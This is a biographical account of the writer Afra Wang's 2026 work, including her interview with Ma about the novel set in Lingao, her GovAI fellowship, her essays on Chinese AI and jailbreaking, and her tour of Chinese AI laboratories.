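Wang had tried to interview Ma while reporting for WIRED, but he did not respond. After the essay came out, he contacted her, and she published their conversation on Concurrent on 17 March. Ma used to be chief editor of Guancha, the nationalist website where the Industrial Party gathered at its peak. He now has a current affairs show with two million subscribers on Bilibili, a Chinese video site.

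The interview's subtitle overstates Ma's role by calling him the novel's "main author". In her introduction, Wang calls him one of the lead writers, and Ma gives the larger role to a writer known as Xiao Feng, who turned the forum posts into a commercial novel and had the final say on its themes. Ma chose the setting, Lingao County, and contributed the latrines mentioned in the interview's title. He was a structural engineer at the time, and he first wrote to recommend that the time travellers dig latrines, because disease would threaten several hundred settlers sooner than any political crisis. He also thought that whoever volunteered for the dirty work would end up in charge.

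Wang told Ma that she had always read the novel as nationalist wish fulfilment. He replied that nationalism came almost automatically to writers with a common ethnic and cultural identity, but that power struggles among the travellers soon overwhelm it in the story. He said the writers were really united by a feeling that China's political system was unworthy of its industry.

Wang objected that the travellers rule as a closed elite over a population without rights, which seemed to her similar to the system the writers were presumably criticising. Ma answered that the novel is at least open about this, and that people can only repair a system they can see. He may be giving the writers a clearer purpose in hindsight than they had, since he also said that they had not theorised any of this and "just wrote what they felt". He also rejects the label "Industrial Party", though Wang introduces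 him as one of its founding voices.

Talking to him gave her "cognitive dissonance". His show covers rural pensions and schoolchildren's mental health, and she believed he cared about ordinary people. But he told her that AI would make most of them economically redundant, perhaps within two to five years, and that many of the people displaced in earlier upheavals of this kind had died. She recognised the tone from some conversations about AI in Silicon Valley.

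### The GovAI fellowship

Wang was a winter fellow at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in a programme that began the day before the WIRED essay appeared. It ran from 19 January to 10 April at GovAI's London office, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*. Fellows received £11,000 to work full-time on a research project of their choice. They spent two weeks exploring the field, then settled on a proposal with a supervisor. The result could be anything from a journal article to a blog post.

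Kuo introduced her as a current fellow on 28 January, and an undated Big Think bio calls her a winter fellow. By about June, a bio in the newsletter of the reading app Matter said she "has been" a fellow. None of the three gives her own start and end dates, so the programme's dates are the best guide.

The bios also leave out what she worked on at GovAI. She may have studied US-China relations, which GovAI lists among its specialities and which would have suited her, but this is a guess.

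In the 2026 version of "China OS vs. America OS", written during those months, Wang describes a theory she constantly heard in "AI safety circles in London". Some researchers worried that countries such as Britain, Indonesia and Singapore were building their national AI systems on free Chinese models, and that China could one day use this dependence against them. Wang told them they were partly right, because Chinese local governments subsidise such models on a large scale. But the companies want profits, and in her view they will stop giving models away as soon as doing so is unprofitable.

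She recorded that conversation in San Francisco shortly after Nvidia's annual conference in March, so she was in California for at least part of the London term. Later that week she went to a demo day at Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, and spent an afternoon pretending to be an encouraging investor. In an essay published in early April, she wrote that she was staying in Farringdon, in central London. The fellowship ended that month, but her bio at Made in China Journal in late May still placed her between the Bay Area and London.

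### January to April

On the day Sinica released Kuo's interview, Wang published *We Are All Wall Dancers Now* (Wang, 2026), an interview with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. Liu's book *The Wall Dancers* follows people who found room for themselves on the Chinese internet, including the founder of a gay dating app and a feminist activist. ChinaTalk republished the interview and announced a podcast episode with Wang about "Chinamaxxing", the trend of young Westerners declaring themselves Chinese. Wang told Liu that most of these admirers did not really care about China. She saw a wide gap between the "Cool China" of Western media and the country itself, which had stayed the same.

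Wang also told Liu that her first podcast, Loud Murmurs, grew out of the period of online feminism that the book describes. This account ties the podcast more closely to China than her 2018 essay did, which was mainly about Hollywood and #MeToo.

"An AI-Maxi New Year", published on 18 February, describes a Spring Festival "drenched in AI", from a short film by the director Jia Zhangke to the robots at the televised gala. Humanoids from the Hangzhou company Unitree performed kung fu and parkour there, and clips reached Western AI circles within hours. Wang later described the mood as "orchestrated optimism" and admitted that her own fascination had lasted only a few days. The post received more likes than anything else she published on Concurrent between January and mid-September, according to her archive.

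On 31 March she published the new "China OS vs. America OS", a sequel to her August 2025 conversation with Du Lei and Hua Han, two former engineers who now invest in Bay Area companies. Du's main argument was that Chinese city governments do the job of California's large venture capital firms, choosing which AI companies will win and competing to back them. He thought late investors from rival cities found it harder to share a company than rival American funds did, because computing subsidies and access to government data depend on which city has invested. Wang added that both countries have a "bloodline politics", in which a researcher's university, supervisor and former laboratory determine who gets money and computing power.

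*The Center and The Periphery*, Wang's essay for the online publication The Ideas Letter, grew out of a change in the meaning of "jailbreaking". To Wang as a teenager, the word meant removing Apple's software locks so that a phone could run pirated games and other unapproved programs. When she came across it again in 2023, it meant tricking an AI model into ignoring its safety rules. In a post introducing the essay on 7 April, she called it "somewhat self-serving", because headlines about Chinese laboratories copying American models made her feel ashamed and then reminded her of herself at school.

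The essay describes a high school in Shanxi, in northern China, where students swapped jailbreaking tutorials like exam notes. Wang bought a cheap iPhone that was locked to a Hong Kong network. A metal sticker under the SIM card got around the lock so that the phone worked on the mainland, though the signal sometimes dropped and she had to refit the sticker every day. She believes that growing up with such half-broken or pirated technology, which she calls "tech debris", taught her generation to treat it as something to take apart and improve. That generation now runs China's AI laboratories. Some American companies accuse these laboratories of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

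She then turns to history for precedents. American publishers sold Charles Dickens's novels in enormous numbers and paid him nothing. Samuel Slater memorised the design of a British spinning machine and rebuilt it in Rhode Island, which Americans thought ingenious and the British considered treason. These stories are good evidence that countries often copy while they are catching up and object to copying once they are ahead. They are less useful for deciding whether distillation is fair, and Wang seems to know this. She writes that she is not sure whether she collected the history to understand the problem or to feel better about herself.

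The essay is also useful for her biography, although one date looks wrong. Wang says she first held an iPod Touch in the summer she started high school, which she dates to 2011 in the closing lines. But she owned an iPhone 4 by her second year of high school and was at college in California in 2012. High school in China lasts three years, so she probably started in 2009, which also fits her remark about nearly seventeen years of devotion to Apple.

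### Nine days in Chinese AI laboratories

At the end of April, Wang joined a group of AI writers, researchers and podcasters on a nine-day tour of Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, organised by SAIL. She was the only member of the group who had grown up in China. They visited almost every major Chinese AI laboratory. On 11 May she published *Mandate of AI* (Wang, 2026), the most ambitious of her 2026 pieces on Concurrent.

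The essay begins with an observation by Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher on the trip, that few Chinese researchers had developed opinions about the economic or long-term social risks of their work. He thought that they were humbler and less driven by ego. Wang agreed that they rarely discussed such things but disliked an explanation based on national temperament. In her view, it depends on who has the authority to say what the future will be. Leaders of Silicon Valley companies believe that they have it, so they speak at length about the fate of humanity. In China the state has that authority. It decides what the technology built by companies is for, and questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of life belong to the state and the academics it funds.

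Her best evidence is that when the visitors asked researchers about their vision for AI, they got nearly the same modest answer each time: "I want AI to replace myself." Wang took this as the safest thing to say to Westerners who might write it down. That is plausible, but if the researchers were choosing their words for foreign guests, their answers are poor evidence of whether they think about social risks in private. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have all publicly said that they are building towards artificial general intelligence, so ambition is not entirely off limits.

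Wang is more convincing about how dependent the laboratories felt on Silicon Valley. Every researcher the group met used Anthropic's Claude through some workaround, and most laboratories showed the visitors screenshots of famous Americans praising their models. One founder said his company had to buy Huawei chips but did not use them. She concluded that almost nobody in these laboratories thought they were in a race with America, let alone close to winning one.

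Wang expected just another product demonstration at Unitree's headquarters. When a small silver robot danced towards her, she was surprised to feel the same awe she had felt as a teenager with her first Apple device. But she notes that the company's founder always says he builds humanoids because it makes money.

Two weeks later she and Liu were guests of Made in China Journal. She argued there that inventors mostly combine existing things, and that people who ask "can China innovate?" wrongly assume innovation comes from a lone genius in a Californian garage.

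### A comment on AI governance

In June Wang contributed to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, ten years after she first wrote for the magazine as a student. Her comment refers to her recent post, "Mandate of AI". Although she had just finished the fellowship, she said she had no strong answer to the question.

Wang was more interested in who could use the best models. Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, only to selected organisations, and Chinese researchers could not legally get it. She expected more such cases and thought the period of widely available frontier AI was ending. She also believed China was falling further behind at the frontier.

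Other contributors did offer ideas. One pointed to Chinese rulings that stop companies from simply dismissing workers because AI is cheaper. Another compared three draft AI laws by Chinese legal scholars, including one that would protect whistleblowers. Wang's comment is more like her essays, describing how power is distributed without proposing policy.

### The autumn and her present role

Wang published nothing on Concurrent between mid-May and September. On 3 September she released The Chinese Founder Atlas, a side project that maps Chinese technology founders by generation, geography and "clan". She built it by vibe coding, which she had discussed in an interview with Liu Xiaopai ten months earlier. The atlas combines the generations she had discussed with Chan and the factions she had discussed with Du and Hua.

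On 14 September she announced an essay in the magazine *Noema* about the poet Charles Baudelaire, the internet in simplified Chinese, and "the creative poverty of safe machines". She had been thinking along these lines since at least June, when she guest-curated Matter's newsletter. Her five recommendations included an essay in which Xiaowei Wang argues that generative AI offers an illusion of freedom while flattening culture. Afra Wang wondered whether people used to such "tamed" material would still dare to watch a truly offensive film.

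Some details are missing for a few of her other pieces. Big Think lists an undated article by her about the immigrants at the foundation of America's progress movement. Her bios from May and June mention work in the Los Angeles Review of Books without giving a title. In their January interview, Liu also credited her with "Another Reckoning with China", which is not among her Concurrent posts since October 2025. It could be the Los Angeles Review of Books piece, though nothing else connects the two.

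Matter's newsletter named two pieces that Wang is proud of, "Mandate of AI" and the WIRED essay. Its bio of her, from about June, is the most recent. It describes her as a writer on technology, China and Silicon Valley who focuses on the AI rivalry between the US and China, writes Concurrent and hosts CyberPink. It gives no employer, and both of her fellowships are in the past. The *Noema* announcement was still her latest post on Concurrent in late October.
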